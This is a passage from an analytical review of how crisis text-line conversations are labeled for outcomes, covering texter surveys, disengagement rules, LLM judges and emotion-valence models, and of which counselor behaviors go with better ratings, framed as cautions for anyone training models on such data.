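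Althoff and colleagues' figures suggest that longer conversations are slightly over-represented among those with an answer. Conversations with an answer averaged 42.6 messages, compared with about 39 for those without one, as calculated from the totals.

A low response rate also leaves few labels for each counselor. Althoff and colleagues wanted to compare counselors rather than single conversations, because even a good counselor has some conversations that end badly. Of 408 counselors, only 113 had more than 15 labeled conversations of at least 30 messages. The researchers compared the top 40 (success rates of 66.3% to 85.5%) with the bottom 40 (42.1% to 58.6%).

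Some of this gap could be luck. A counselor with a true success rate of 60% and only 16 ratings will usually have an observed rate between 38% and 81%. Observed rates vary less for counselors with more ratings, but a service that rewarded or copied its "best" counselors based on so few ratings would often choose the wrong ones.

Other services have similar response rates. The Danish national child helpline held 444 text sessions about suicide, but Sindahl, Cote and colleagues, in *Texting for help*, could analyze only the 102 (23%) that the child had rated at the end.

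### Gratitude and change

Texters can rate a conversation as helpful even if they feel no less depressed afterward. In Gould and colleagues' survey, 41,883 texters felt as depressed as before or more so, but only 11,597 of all respondents found the conversation unhelpful. At least 30,000 people, or 35% of respondents, must therefore have found it helpful without feeling less depressed.

Texters may be right to call a conversation helpful even if it does not ease their depression, because half an hour of kind attention may be valuable in itself. But a developer who trains on the helpfulness label is training on something broader than relief, perhaps mostly on how the texter felt about the counselor.

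The survey supports that reading. The share of texters who found the conversation helpful rose from 14.5% among those who strongly disagreed that their counselor was genuinely concerned to 98.1% among those who strongly agreed. No other factor that Gould and colleagues examined had nearly as strong an association with helpfulness. The share who felt more hopeful also rose with perceived concern, from 8.9% to 62.0%, but this association was weaker.

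One explanation is that a counselor's concern helps people. Another is that texters form one overall impression and answer both questions with it, since they see the questions within minutes of each other. The survey cannot separate these explanations. In either case, texters who rate concern are judging the counselor rather than reporting how they themselves are doing. Their rating is somewhat like a preference rating, except that they never see an alternative reply.

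Different labels can conflict. Texters under 14 were more likely than those aged 14 to 24 to find the conversation helpful, but among suicidal texters, the under-14s were more likely to end the conversation feeling more suicidal. Training a model on helpfulness labels would reward the way counselors write to these younger texters, while training it on labels for suicidal feelings might discourage it.

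The choice of label also affects comparisons between services. Nearly 90% of suicidal texters at Crisis Text Line found their conversation helpful, compared with about two-thirds of suicidal people who used web chat at the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (the American crisis line network now called 988). But almost the same share felt less suicidal afterwards, 46.1% of texters and 45% of chat users. Differences in the surveys or in who answered them may explain part of this. Still, someone who pooled the two services' data and used helpfulness as the label would conclude that the chat counselors were much worse, and the answers about suicidal feelings give little support for that.

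LaForge and colleagues' interviews with 39 young adults, 26 of whom had used a crisis text service, help explain such answers. One texter, whom the researchers call Taylor, found texting calming and good for clearing her head but did not think it made her significantly less suicidal. She would probably have marked the conversation as helpful and her suicidal feelings as unchanged. Another, Wyn, said "I don't feel like I get any help from the text lines" but usually found the act of asking for help steadying. Wyn might well have chosen "better" in a survey that asked only about feelings, even though the counselor's replies had little to do with the improvement.

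The interviewees valued being able to think before answering and to edit what they wrote. They disliked generic replies, and also advice given before they felt understood. One had asked a counselor not to suggest breathing exercises because they did not work for him, but was offered them anyway. Another wanted validation "around the specifics of what I shared". A single yes-or-no answer about helpfulness omits these details.

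Some also feared that admitting to suicidal thoughts would bring the police or a forced hospital stay, and the researchers found hints that people adjusted how much they disclosed to avoid this. Crisis Text Line tells texters that their feedback is anonymous, but texters who doubt this might still choose "less suicidal" in the survey out of the same fear.

Return visits are also an unsafe label. Wyn, one of the interviewees, kept texting despite finding the services unhelpful, because texting was the first kind of help that came to mind in a bad moment. The interviews come from a mostly white and LGBTQ+ convenience sample in Oregon, so they show possible reasons for a rating but not how common those reasons are.

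Surveys can avoid vague questions about change by asking about distress both before and after the conversation. The Lifeline's chat service did this, and researchers could link 13,130 pairs of surveys. But questions at the start can drive people away. Spahn and colleagues note that the Quebec platform lost many users at a screening question about personal information.

### Relief at the end and safety later

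A survey sent within minutes of a conversation cannot measure whether the person is safe a day or a week later, which is what a crisis service hopes for. The best evidence on how immediate ratings relate to later outcomes comes from phone calls.

Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 adults an average of 13 days after they had called the Lifeline while suicidal. Of these callers, 97.7% said the call had helped them, and 88.1% said it had stopped them, at least a little, from killing themselves. But 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts again since the call, so at least 38% of all the callers had such thoughts again and still said the call had helped.

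Those calls did not necessarily fail. Suicidal thoughts often come back, and getting someone through one night may be all that a call can do. More worryingly, 51.6% of callers who had been extremely likely to act on their thoughts had suicidal thoughts again, compared with 27.9% of those who had been not at all likely to act, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the call. A helpfulness label would therefore not reveal the first group's higher risk.

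Callers' ratings of what the counselor did were more informative. Those who rated their counselor higher on connection, solving problems together and managing safety were less likely to have had suicidal thoughts since the call, though the ratings were more strongly associated with helpfulness. Gould and colleagues collected the ratings and the reports of suicidal thoughts in the same interview, so callers who had recovered by then may have remembered their counselor more kindly.

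An earlier study of callers, from 2007, avoided this problem by asking them to rate their own state during the call and again two to three weeks later. According to Gould and colleagues, intent to die at the end of the call was the strongest independent predictor of later suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts. Hopelessness and psychological pain continued to fall in the weeks after the call, but intent to die did not.

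This is probably the best argument for an immediate label, and it favors asking directly about intent rather than helpfulness. Crisis Text Line's question is similar, but it measures change, and a texter can feel less suicidal than an hour ago and still intend to die. The 2007 result also concerns prediction. Someone who ends a call with strong intent may have started it with even stronger intent, so a label that predicts danger well could still be a poor measure of what the counselor achieved.

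These results may not carry over to texting, where people are younger and write instead of speaking. Gould and colleagues' 2022 survey of texters had no later follow-up. Spahn and colleagues found that the evidence on crisis services is mainly short-term and call for research on long-term outcomes.

Deaths are the most important outcome, but they can't serve as labels for single conversations. In April 2026, Gorman reported for Reuters on a Harvard-based study of the two and a half years after the 988 number launched. Thousands fewer young Americans than expected died by suicide in that period, and the reductions were greatest in the ten states with the most 988 calls. This is encouraging evidence for the service as a whole, but it doesn't show which conversations or replies helped.

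A service could instead put more effort into following up with a small random sample of texters. In Gould and colleagues' phone study, 77% of the callers whom counselors approached agreed to further contact. Interviewers then tried to reach 620 eligible people and interviewed 437, each of whom received $50. Together these rates imply that a little over half of those approached would respond, compared with about a fifth for automatic surveys.

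A few thousand such interviews could do more to show whether an immediate label is valid than another million survey answers. The service would also have to keep each texter's phone number linked to the conversation at least until the interview was over, and de-identification removes that link.

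## Outcome labels computed from the text

Most texters never answer a survey, but a program that infers outcomes from transcripts can label all of a service's conversations, including those of people who left early. Some methods also score each message, which shows roughly when the texter's mood changed. But the program has only the texter's words, which may be polite rather than sincere.

### When the texter stops replying

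The simplest computed label records disengagement. When a Crisis Text Line texter goes quiet, the counselor follows a standard procedure for closing the conversation, which includes stock check-in phrases. *Hanging in the Balance* uses a rule that marks a conversation as disengaged if the counselor's last message contains one of these phrases, such as "haven't heard from you" or "wanted to check in", or a question that the texter never answered.

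A counselor who sends a check-in has already judged that the texter has left, so the rule works without a model of emotion. Disengagement also matters in itself, because a texter can leave a chat much more easily than a client can leave an office, and there is usually no next session where the counselor could fix what went wrong.

The part of the rule about unanswered questions is less reliable. If a texter has already said goodbye and doesn't reply when the counselor signs off with "You'll text us again if tonight gets harder, right?", the rule counts a good ending as a failure. The rule could also miss a texter who says she doesn't want to talk anymore and gets a kind farewell with no question in it. Neither *Hanging in the Balance* nor the later study by Nguyen and colleagues reports how often the rule is wrong.

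Even a rule that detected every case of disengagement would not show why the texter disengaged. Nguyen and colleagues mention a dead phone battery as a rare innocent cause, and a texter might also fall asleep or hide the phone when a parent walks in. Rodriguez-Brazzarola, Tripodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Applying Natural Language Processing to Understand Disengagement In Text-Based Crisis Interventions* that disengagement is common and that slow response times and short messages from the texter help predict it, but they left the reasons for it to future work.

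Accidents would mostly add noise if they were equally common in good and bad conversations. But a battery is more likely to run out during a long conversation, so the label may be slightly unfair to counselors who take their time. *Hanging in the Balance* reduced this unfairness by pairing disengaged conversations with successful ones of the same length.

The rule also identifies only failures. *Hanging in the Balance* counted a conversation as a success if the texter had finished it and then rated it as helpful. Conversations that closed properly but had no rating were in neither group. A developer who copied this design would still need a survey rating for every successful conversation.

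### A language model scores the ending

Nguyen and colleagues wanted a label that covered every conversation and distinguished degrees of success. They used an LLM judge, a language model that scores text against written instructions. Theirs was a 9-billion-parameter Google model. It reads the last six turns of a conversation and gives a score from 1 to 5:

| Score | How the conversation ends |
|---|---|
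| 1 | The texter disengages or withdraws |
| 2 | Minimal improvement, with moderate doubt or distress |
| 3 | Some signs of feeling supported, but slight hesitancy or distress |
| 4 | Moderately supported, calmer or more hopeful |
| 5 | Clearly supported or calmer, with a sense of closure |

The model receives an example for each score and an instruction to use the whole scale. In the 148,800 conversations that Nguyen and colleagues used to study counselors' improvement, 8% scored 1, 20% scored 2, 20% scored 3, 29% scored 4 and 23% scored 5. These scores are spread much more evenly than texters' helpfulness ratings, which are nearly all positive, so a model could learn more from the scores. Some of the evenness may come from the instruction to use the whole scale.

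Two checks of the judge both gave 94%, but they measure different things. In the automatic check, the judge scored 94% of the conversations that the disengagement rule had flagged at 3 or lower. Random scores with the same distribution would have reached about 48%, the share of all conversations in the main dataset that scored 3 or lower.

The rank correlation between the judge's scores and the rule was 0.47. This is hard to interpret without knowing how many texters disengaged, because that number limits how closely a yes-or-no label can correlate with a five-point score. Given the spread of scores above, the correlation would be about 0.80 if 28% of texters disengaged and the judge gave a 1 or 2 to exactly those conversations. It would be only 0.48 if 8% disengaged and the judge gave a 1 to exactly those conversations. Some disagreement between the judge and the rule is desirable, because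 a conversation should score low if the texter stays to the end in despair, even though that texter has not disengaged.

One of the researchers also agreed with the judge on 47 of 50 pairs of endings, which is the other 94% figure. The scores in each pair differed by at least two points, so the check shows that the judge can distinguish a good ending from a clearly worse one. It doesn't show whether a 5 is better than a 4, or a 4 better than a 3, and 72% of conversations received one of those three scores.

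Nguyen and colleagues also compared each counselor's average score in two interleaved sets of 25 early conversations. The two averages correlated at 0.45, compared with almost zero when the sets came from different counselors. Since the platform assigns texters at random, the scores must reflect something stable about the counselor. That could be skill, but could also be a habit of closing warmly, which draws warm goodbyes.

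The judge reads only the last six turns, so its score doesn't account for how the texter felt at the beginning. A man who arrives with a plan to kill himself and leaves shaken but safe may score lower than a student who was only mildly worried about an exam.

### Scoring the emotion in every message

Measuring change requires a score for each message. Crisis Text Line's researchers first tried VADER, a widely used tool that rates text with a dictionary of emotional words. It often confused positive and negative emotion. On a scale from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), VADER gave 0.85 both to "I feel like everyone really cares about me" and to the same sentence with "nobody" in place of "everyone".

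*Assessing effective de-escalation of crisis conversations using transformer-based models and trend statistics* (Tripodi, Buda and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces BERT-EV, which scores the emotional valence of a whole message. It scored those two sentences 0.630 and 0.335. BERT-EV starts from BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers added four layers of artificial neurons that reduce BERT's representation of a message to a single number, then trained the whole model on examples with known scores.

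The training data included 5,542 social media posts and 1,549 synthetic messages. The researchers created the synthetic messages by asking GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write texts that a person in crisis or recovering from one might send, using words from a dictionary of emotional ratings. They varied the age of the imagined writer and asked for simple language, since texters write on average at about a fourth-grade reading level.

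Each synthetic message received the rating of its seed word. One message that begins "Feeling really lost and scared" but then turns to staying positive has a training score of 0.6, on the positive side of neutral. BERT-EV can account for context that VADER misses, but some of its training scores came from a word list.

The mean squared error on held-out training examples was 0.034, a typical error of about 0.18 on the scale from 0 to 1. A difference of 0.1 between two messages' scores therefore means little on its own.

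For a separate test, the researchers selected real messages from Reddit and paid people on a crowdsourcing site to rate them. They kept 385 messages, with a median of 80 raters per message, and used the average rating as the correct answer. They dropped 40 messages with inconsistent ratings, which probably made the test a little easier.

BERT-EV's rank correlation with the raters was 0.643, compared with 0.594 for Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model, and 0.518 for VADER. Given two random messages, BERT-EV would order them as the raters did about 82% of the time, Llama 80% and VADER 76%. With different instructions, Llama's correlation rose to 0.628. BERT-EV clearly beat VADER's word list but only narrowly beat Llama, which dates from 2024 and is small by current standards. BERT-EV's main advantage over Llama is that it runs about six times as fast and needs no graphics card.

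The test is less informative about crisis messages, because half of the Reddit messages had average ratings between 0.461 and 0.576, close to neutral, and texters often write much more negative messages. Tripodi and colleagues list some invented messages of the kind texters send, and BERT-EV's scores for them are worrying. It gave 0.332 to one beginning "Imma gon end this for good", 0.300 to one about skipping classes and 0.228 to one about a fight with a friend, which makes the apparent suicide threat the least negative of the three. Llama gave the threat 0.0 and scored the other two well above it. BERT-EV also did worse than Llama on the most positive quarter of the Reddit messages, and a recovering texter's messages should fall at that end of the scale.

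#### From message scores to a trend

To label a conversation, Tripodi and colleagues apply the Mann-Kendall trend test to the scores *v*₁ to *vₙ* of the texter's *n* messages. The test compares every message with every later one. It adds 1 if the later score is higher and subtracts 1 if it is lower:

*S* = Σ sign(*vⱼ* − *vᵢ*), over all pairs with *i* < *j*

If *S* is positive and there are no ties, the test then computes

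*Z* = (*S* − 1) / √[*n*(*n* − 1)(2*n* + 5) / 18]

At the usual threshold, a *Z* above 1.96 counts as a significant rise. Because *S* uses only the direction of each difference, a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. The result also depends on the number of messages. With four or fewer, *Z* cannot reach 1.96 even if every message is more positive than the last. "No significant trend" therefore does not mean that the texter failed to improve, and a developer should not code it as a bad outcome.

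Tripodi and colleagues compared these trends with how conversations with acutely suicidal texters ended. In 59,400 conversations the texter and counselor agreed on a safety plan, and in 24,379 a supervisor decided that emergency services were needed. Valence was more likely to rise significantly in the conversations with a safety plan. It fell significantly in fewer than 1% of all these conversations, and nearly all of those ended in an emergency intervention.

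This is useful evidence that the scores reflect something clinically important. But the supervisors could read the same messages that BERT-EV scored. If a texter keeps writing that he will die tonight, his words lower the valence score and also lead the supervisor to call for help. The score and the supervisor's decision would then agree even if neither reflected how he felt afterwards.

Tripodi and colleagues did not compare the trends with texters' survey answers. Crisis Text Line's *Spotlight on Genuine Concern in Text-based Crisis Conversations* summarizes the nearest evidence, which comes from Buda and colleagues. Texters were more likely to rate a counselor as genuinely concerned when the counselor's messages had higher valence. Because that finding is about the counselor's tone, it doesn't show that texters whose own valence rose felt better. Crisis Text Line could check whether they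 did, since it has survey answers from tens of thousands of texters a year.

Tripodi and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to validate BERT-EV on real crisis messages and test it for bias between demographic groups. The validation would require extensive hand-scoring by the service's own staff. BERT-EV works only in English, although *Multilingual Natural Language Processing for Clinical Research* (Tripodi, Buda and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting an English valence model for Spanish conversations.

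### From emotion labels to distress

*Empath*, the study of grief conversations with Black texters, scores messages in two steps. A small language model reads each message along with the five before it and chooses one of 37 emotions, which social work researchers had identified in a sample of the conversations. A published dictionary then gives the valence *v* of the emotion's name, and distress is

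*d* = 1 − *v*

"Hopeless" has a valence of 0.060, so its distress is 0.940, while the distress for "hopeful" is 0.053. *Empath* evaluates a counselor's message by comparing the distress in the texter's messages immediately before and after it. If distress falls by more than 0.1, the counselor's message counts as followed by de-escalation.

This measure gives each counselor message its own outcome, which would be convenient for training. But that outcome depends only on the next message. A good question may bring out something painful, which would then count against the counselor who asked it.

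The fixed scores also create odd results. "Overwhelm" has a distress score of 0.704, so a texter who goes from hopeless to overwhelmed counts as having de-escalated. If she becomes a little less hopeless but is still labeled hopeless, her score stays the same. The label "self", which covers both self-doubt and self-awareness, takes its valence of 0.704 from the ordinary word "self" and counts as positive. The model gave this label to 2,844 texter messages, or 4.7% of them. "Longing" also counts as positive, even when a texter misses someone who has died.

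Human annotators had labeled each of 493 messages with one of the 37 emotions. Given each message alone, the model matched their label 36.9% of the time, against 3.5% for random guessing. Many errors confused similar emotions, such as hopelessness and worthlessness. When the researchers grouped the labels into positive, negative and neutral, agreement rose to 84.2%, against 58.2% for guessing.

The main analysis instead gives the model the preceding messages, which lowers exact agreement to 30.2%. *Empath* defends this choice by arguing that the annotators worked without context and that context makes the sequence of labels more coherent. That may be right, but the choice greatly affects the outcomes. Across the full set of conversations, 63.7% ended with the texter in a positive emotion when the model had context and 37.6% when it did not, so a developer could change more than a quarter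 of the outcomes with this one setting.

#### Misread dialect

The model also mislabeled some messages in African American Language, the variety of English that many African Americans use. In a paraphrased example, a texter writes "I feel so alone n having to keep dis away for my kids" and adds that her son is about the only person who understands. The model labeled this "hopeful" because she mentioned her son understanding her.

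*Empath* argues that such errors have little effect on its overall patterns. A dialect classifier rated African American Language the most likely variety for about 6% of texts, and did so with high confidence for fewer than 1%. This argument is reasonable for averages but weaker for training data, because the errors fall on particular people. In this case, the distress score would drop to 0.053 when the texter said she was alone. A model trained on such scores could learn that the counselor's previous message was an excellent reply to someone who writes like her.

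### One conversation, four labels

Suppose a woman whose mother recently died sends the six messages below, and a counselor replies to each. The emotion labels and valence scores are invented but plausible, and the distress figures are those *Empath* would assign to those labels.

| Texter's message | Valence | Emotion label | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| "my mom died in march and i cant do this" | 0.22 | hopeless | 0.940 |
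| "havent slept, its all too much" | 0.27 | overwhelm | 0.704 |
| "i just want her back" | 0.31 | longing | 0.396 |
| "i should have called her that night" | 0.29 | regret | 0.801 |
| "talking about her helps a bit" | 0.52 | hopeful | 0.053 |
| "ok thank you" | 0.60 | gratitude | 0.078 |

After the client's last message, the counselor asks whether anyone could stay with her that night. The client's phone has run out of power, so she never sees the question. The counselor waits, sends a check-in and closes the conversation.

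The disengagement rule marks the conversation as a failure. Scoring it is harder for the LLM judge because the last six turns contain signs of relief followed by silence. The judge's instructions assign a 1 to disengagement and a 4 to a texter who is moderately calmer, so it might give a 2 or a 3.

The valence trend marks the conversation as a success. Valence rises in 14 of the 15 pairs of messages and falls in one, so *S* is 13 and *Z* is 2.25. But the result depends on the polite ending. Without "ok thank you", *S* is 8 and *Z* is 1.71, which is not significant, so the conversation would not be labeled a de-escalation.

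*Empath* scores show de-escalation after three of the five replies between the client's messages. Two of these results are doubtful, because over those two steps she went from hopeless to overwhelmed and then to longing for her mother. Her distress score rose by 0.405 when she admitted her regret, which makes the reply before it look harmful, but she may have admitted it because she had come to trust the counselor.

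Suppose that her phone was working, and that she wrote "ok thank you" because she felt misunderstood and wanted to leave. The transcript and all four labels would not change. A developer could discard conversations on which the methods disagree, which would remove many doubtful cases, including this one. But if she had answered the counselor's question with a polite goodbye, the methods might well have all labeled the conversation a success, even though she felt misunderstood.

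### Distress that might have fallen anyway

Scores computed from the text usually improve during a crisis conversation, even when the method is simple. Mazzer, Curll and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia’s Online Chat Service*, counted emotional words in 6,618 chats from April to June 2023. They divided each chat into thirds and used six word lists, two of which they developed with crisis workers and people who had experienced crises.

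Words on the distress list fell from an average of 3.64 in the first third to 1.70 in the last, and words on the suicidality list fell from 1.93 to 1.08. Surprisingly, positive words also became slightly less frequent. The researchers suggest that people may feel hope or relief at first because they have decided to seek help, and that most want to escape intense distress rather than to feel happy.

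The distress and suicidality figures may also fall because people write less near the end. Both are plain counts, so shorter messages would lower them even if the person's mood stayed the same. For four ready-made word lists, the researchers used scores that adjust for the amount of text. On these scores, negative emotion fell by 0.39 standard deviations and suffering by 0.49, compared with 0.79 for the distress count. The lists contain different words, so this comparison is only suggestive, but message length could explain part of the larger fall in the distress count.

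Mazzer and colleagues acknowledge that word lists miss negation, sarcasm and misspellings, and that they have not checked their results against people's own reports. "Stop" was among the most common words on the suicidality list, so "I can't stop crying" would presumably count toward suicidality.

They also argue that their method avoids the selection bias of surveys because it does not depend on who chooses to answer. But they analyzed only chats in which the person had sent at least ten messages, which were 32% of the 20,569 chats that a crisis worker had answered. This minimum excludes people who left early, whom surveys also miss.

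A more basic problem is that any measure of change can show improvement even when the counselor didn't help. People tend to contact a service when they feel worst, so many would feel somewhat better an hour later without any help. They also usually describe the problem first and discuss what to do later, so negative words would become rarer even if their mood stayed the same. *Empath* found that average distress also fell in crisis conversations written entirely by language models, where no real person was upset or received help.

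A fall in distress that was the same in every conversation would do little harm to training, because it would not change how the conversations rank from best to worst. But some kinds of distress probably pass faster than others, so a label based on change can still be confounded.

A service could roughly estimate the natural decline in distress by asking people to rate their distress when they join the queue and again when a counselor becomes free. Waiting can itself be upsetting, so this would probably underestimate how much people calm down on their own.

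## Counselor behaviors that go with better outcomes

Once conversations have outcome labels, researchers can look for counselor habits that are more common in the ones that ended well. Such a habit may help texters, or it may be easier to keep up when a conversation is already going well, so the findings below are only associations.

Althoff and colleagues used conversations from 2013 and 2014 to look for behaviors that go with better outcomes. They compared the 40 most and 40 least successful counselors, judged by how often texters felt better. Counselors at this service picked texters from a queue, but the successful ones don't seem to have picked easier cases. Both groups took the texter at the top of the queue about 60% of the time and saw similar mixes of problems. The successful counselors also did better across all kinds of problem, so their success didn't come just from specializing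 in one.

### Answering an unclear first message

Texters often give very little information at first. Althoff and colleagues looked at each texter's first long message, which usually answers an invitation to say more, and treated shorter messages as more ambiguous. Texters whose messages were shorter were less likely to feel better afterwards.

The researchers then compared how counselors answered nearly identical openings. They grouped opening messages that shared many of the same words and word pairs, giving more weight to rare ones. Of 12,770 openings, 4,829 fell into 589 such groups. Simple search patterns then picked out features of the counselors' replies:

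| Feature of the reply | More successful counselors | Less successful counselors |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in words | 15.8 | 11.8 |
| Checks understanding ("that sounds like...") | 12.6% | 4.1% |
| Checks for suicidal thoughts | 13.5% | 10.3% |
| Thanks the texter for reaching out | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Hedges ("maybe") | 41.4% | 36.8% |
| Expresses surprise | 3.3% | 2.8% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for surprise. The largest relative difference is in checking understanding, which successful counselors did about three times as often. Even so, the search patterns detected a check in only one in eight of their replies to an unclear opening. These patterns count phrases and don't measure whether the counselor had understood the texter correctly.

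Successful counselors received openings from texters that averaged 12.1 words, compared with 10.7 for other counselors, and longer openings go with better outcomes. Althoff and colleagues take the difference as a sign that texters did not reach counselors entirely at random.

Successful counselors also seemed to adapt more as a conversation developed. The researchers divided each conversation into fifths and measured how much counselors' wording differed between conversations that ended well and those that ended badly. The wording was similar at the start and then diverged, more so for successful counselors. Althoff and colleagues conclude that these counselors notice when a conversation is going badly and change their approach. The change may instead start with the texters. A counselor who follows the texter closely will write about coping when the texter is recovering and about danger when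 the texter is not, even without judging how the conversation is going.

### Stock phrases and a counselor's own voice

Crisis Text Line gives its counselors a bank of common phrases, which helps them find the right words under pressure. Texters seem to notice when counselors rely on it too much. Buda and colleagues measured the share of a counselor's messages that were almost identical to one of the 500 most common counselor messages. When that share was higher, texters were slightly less likely to rate the counselor as genuinely concerned. In interviews with LaForge and colleagues, young adults also complained about generic replies.

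Althoff and colleagues counted how many replies were similar to each counselor's answer to an opening message. Successful counselors wrote less common replies, but the replies in conversations that ended well were no less common than those in conversations that ended badly. A developer who trained a model on single labeled conversations might therefore miss this pattern, which appears only when each counselor's conversations are taken together.

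Counselors also move away from the training material on their own. In *Finding Your Voice*, Zhang, Filbin and colleagues (2019) followed 3,475 Crisis Text Line counselors through their first 120 conversations. They gave a simple model two conversations by the same counselor, one from the first 20 and one from the last 20. The model identified the later one correctly 86% of the time from the counselor's words but only 57% of the time from the texter's, so a change in the kind of texter explains little of the change in counselors' language.

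To measure how varied a counselor's language is, Zhang and colleagues estimated the probability *p* of each word from some of the counselor's conversations. They then calculated how surprising the words of another conversation were:

*H* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*wᵢ*)

Here *w*₁ to *wₙ* are the *N* words sampled from the conversation. A counselor who writes much the same thing to everyone gets a low *H*. If *p* is estimated from a colleague's conversations instead, *H* measures how distinctive the counselor is. With experience, 58% of counselors became more varied across their own conversations and 73% became more distinct from their peers.

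The extra variety appeared mostly in the middle of conversations, where counselors explore the problem and look for ways to cope. Goodbyes became slightly more uniform. Experienced counselors used fewer words from the training material, such as "elaborate" and "understandable", and more specific ones, such as "therapist" and "meditation". They also became more casual, using "hey" and "gotcha" more often.

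Among counselors who had completed 80 to 120 conversations, texters found 89% of rated conversations helpful for the third with the most varied language and 86% for the third with the least varied. Easy cases might have led to both varied language and good ratings, so Zhang and colleagues also compared variety in conversations 40 to 80 with later ratings. A significant difference remained. The three-point gap is small, though, and the researchers acknowledge that varied language might sometimes mean a counselor is drifting away from good practice.

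A counselor's language can change without the counselor getting better. Nguyen and colleagues compared the first and latest 50 conversations of counselors who had at least 125. Outcomes improved on average, but 36% of counselors did not improve at all. Both studies leave out the many volunteers who stopped earlier. A developer who wants good examples for fine-tuning cannot simply select the most experienced counselors.

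### Looking back or moving forward

A counselor has to decide when to stop exploring a problem and start working on it. Althoff and colleagues studied this with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each message comes from an unseen stage of the conversation. A conversation can stay in its current stage or move to the next, but it can't skip one or go back. Each stage has its own word probabilities, separate for counselors and texters. For messages *m*₁ to *mₙ* in stages *s*₁ to *sₙ*, the model's probability is

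∏ᵢ P(*sᵢ* | *sᵢ₋₁*) · ∏ P(*w* | *sᵢ*), with the second product over the words *w* in *mᵢ*

The model learned the stages without stage labels. Training adjusted its probabilities to fit the conversations as well as possible. The researchers chose five stages because the result was easy to interpret: introductions, introducing the problem, exploring it, solving it and wrapping up. Typical counselor words in the fourth stage include "hobbies", "activities" and "distract". The researchers then found the most probable sequence of stages for each conversation.

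Successful counselors got through the early stages sooner, especially the introduction of the problem, and spent more of the conversation on solving it. This held among conversations of similar length, and after the researchers gave good and bad outcomes equal weight. But a texter who explains herself clearly also makes it easier to reach problem solving, so the difference may not be entirely due to the counselor.

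Texters also wrote more about the future as a conversation went on, and those who did so most were more likely to feel better. Those who felt better also used "I" and "me" less relative to words for other people, and their language became more positive. Texters were about 4 to 5% more likely to use such words if the counselor's previous message had used them, which might mean that counselors can prompt a change in perspective. But both people would also use words about the future if they were already discussing it, whoever raised the subject.

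#### Scoring the direction of a reply

Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil studied the same choice with a different method, which needs no hand-labeled examples. It estimates whether a counselor's phrase refers back to what the texter has said or moves the conversation forward. In the case of the texter who had been alone for four days, a reply that calls this "really lonely" makes sense after only a narrow range of messages, mostly about isolation, but almost anything could follow it. If the counselor instead asks whether there is one person she could message, the question could follow many kinds of message, but most answers will be about friends and relatives.

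For each phrase *w*, the researchers collected the texter messages that came just before it and just after it. They turned every message into a list of 25 numbers, so that messages on similar subjects had similar numbers, and measured how far each set spread around its center. The phrase's orientation is

Ω(*w*) = σ_before(*w*) − σ_after(*w*)

where σ is the average distance from the center. If the messages before a phrase have a spread of 0.6 and those after it 0.8, its orientation is −0.2 and it looks back. A positive score means that it moves forward. Averaging over phrases gives a score for each sentence, and each counselor message keeps both its lowest and its highest sentence score, because a counselor can sympathize in one sentence and ask about next steps in the following one.

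Zhang labeled 400 sentences by hand to check the scores. Sentences that reflected the texter's feelings or affirmed their strengths tended to score as backward-looking, and those about solving problems tended to score as forward-looking. Questions that explored the problem scored near the middle.

Texters rated conversations as helpful more often when counselors looked back more. To reduce the influence of difficult texters, the researchers also compared 1,495 counselors, measuring how much each one looked back or moved forward in half of their conversations and using the ratings from the other half. Counselors who looked back more still had a larger share of helpful ratings, with an effect size of 0.30 standard deviations. If these shares follow a bell curve, a counselor from the group that looked back more would have a higher share than one from the other group about 58% of the time. Moving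 forward less had a smaller effect, at 0.13 standard deviations.

Counselors who moved forward less had longer conversations, with an effect size of 0.54, but counselors who looked back more had slightly shorter ones. The researchers suggest that texters may return to a concern that nobody has properly addressed. Treating short conversations as successes would therefore reward sympathetic replies, as the helpfulness label does, but it would also reward moving forward, which the helpfulness label slightly discourages.

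These results exclude the conversations in which the counselor assessed the risk of suicide, about 30% of them. Counselors are supposed to ask direct questions early in such conversations. A model that learned from the other conversations to look back more could therefore be too slow to ask a suicidal texter about immediate danger.

#### Suggestions that come too soon

The two studies seem to disagree about how quickly counselors should move on. Successful counselors in the first reached problem solving sooner, while those with the most helpful ratings in the second looked back more. But the studies measure different outcomes, the first whether the texter feels better and the second whether the conversation helped. Both findings could also be true of the same counselor. One who shows early on that she has understood the problem may start discussing solutions sooner, and can keep affirming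 the texter's ideas during that discussion.

Examples from Nguyen and colleagues suggest that timing matters. They had a language model summarize how counselors' replies at difficult moments changed over their careers, and trained it to favor changes that distinguished counselors who improved from those who did not. One counselor who improved came to put "reassurance and encouragement over detailed questioning". Another, who did not improve, became more focused on solving problems. When a texter wrote that they had been sad for so long they couldn't remember being happy, this counselor asked about journaling.

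Another counselor who improved became quicker to ask what had happened and expressed care more directly, so the examples don't support a simple rule against questions. A third counselor, who did not improve, remained empathetic throughout. Nguyen and colleagues present six such cases to illustrate their method and do not count how often each kind of change occurred.

### Matching the texter

Buda and colleagues tested 140 measurements of language and timing, many of which compare the counselor with the texter. They used a form of logistic regression that drops measurements adding little to the prediction, which left 80. The table shows some of those most strongly linked to genuine concern. An odds ratio above 1 means that higher values of that measurement go with better ratings.

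| Measurement, increased by one standard deviation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Counselor's average emotional valence | 1.53 |
| Total words from the counselor | 1.17 |
| Counselor's formality relative to the texter's | 1.15 |
| Share of counselor turns with an affirmation | 1.10 |
| Share of stock messages | 0.94 |
| Counselor's reply time relative to the texter's | 0.94 |
| Share of counselor turns that disclose something personal | 0.93 |
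| Gap in reading level | 0.90 |
| Counselor's words per turn relative to the texter's | 0.77 |
| Gap in emotional valence | 0.66 |

Most of these effects are small. About 86% of texters gave a positive rating, or odds of roughly 6.1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.53 raises the share to about 90%, and multiplying them by 0.94 lowers it to about 85%. These conversions are approximate because the researchers trained the model on equal numbers of each of the five possible answers.

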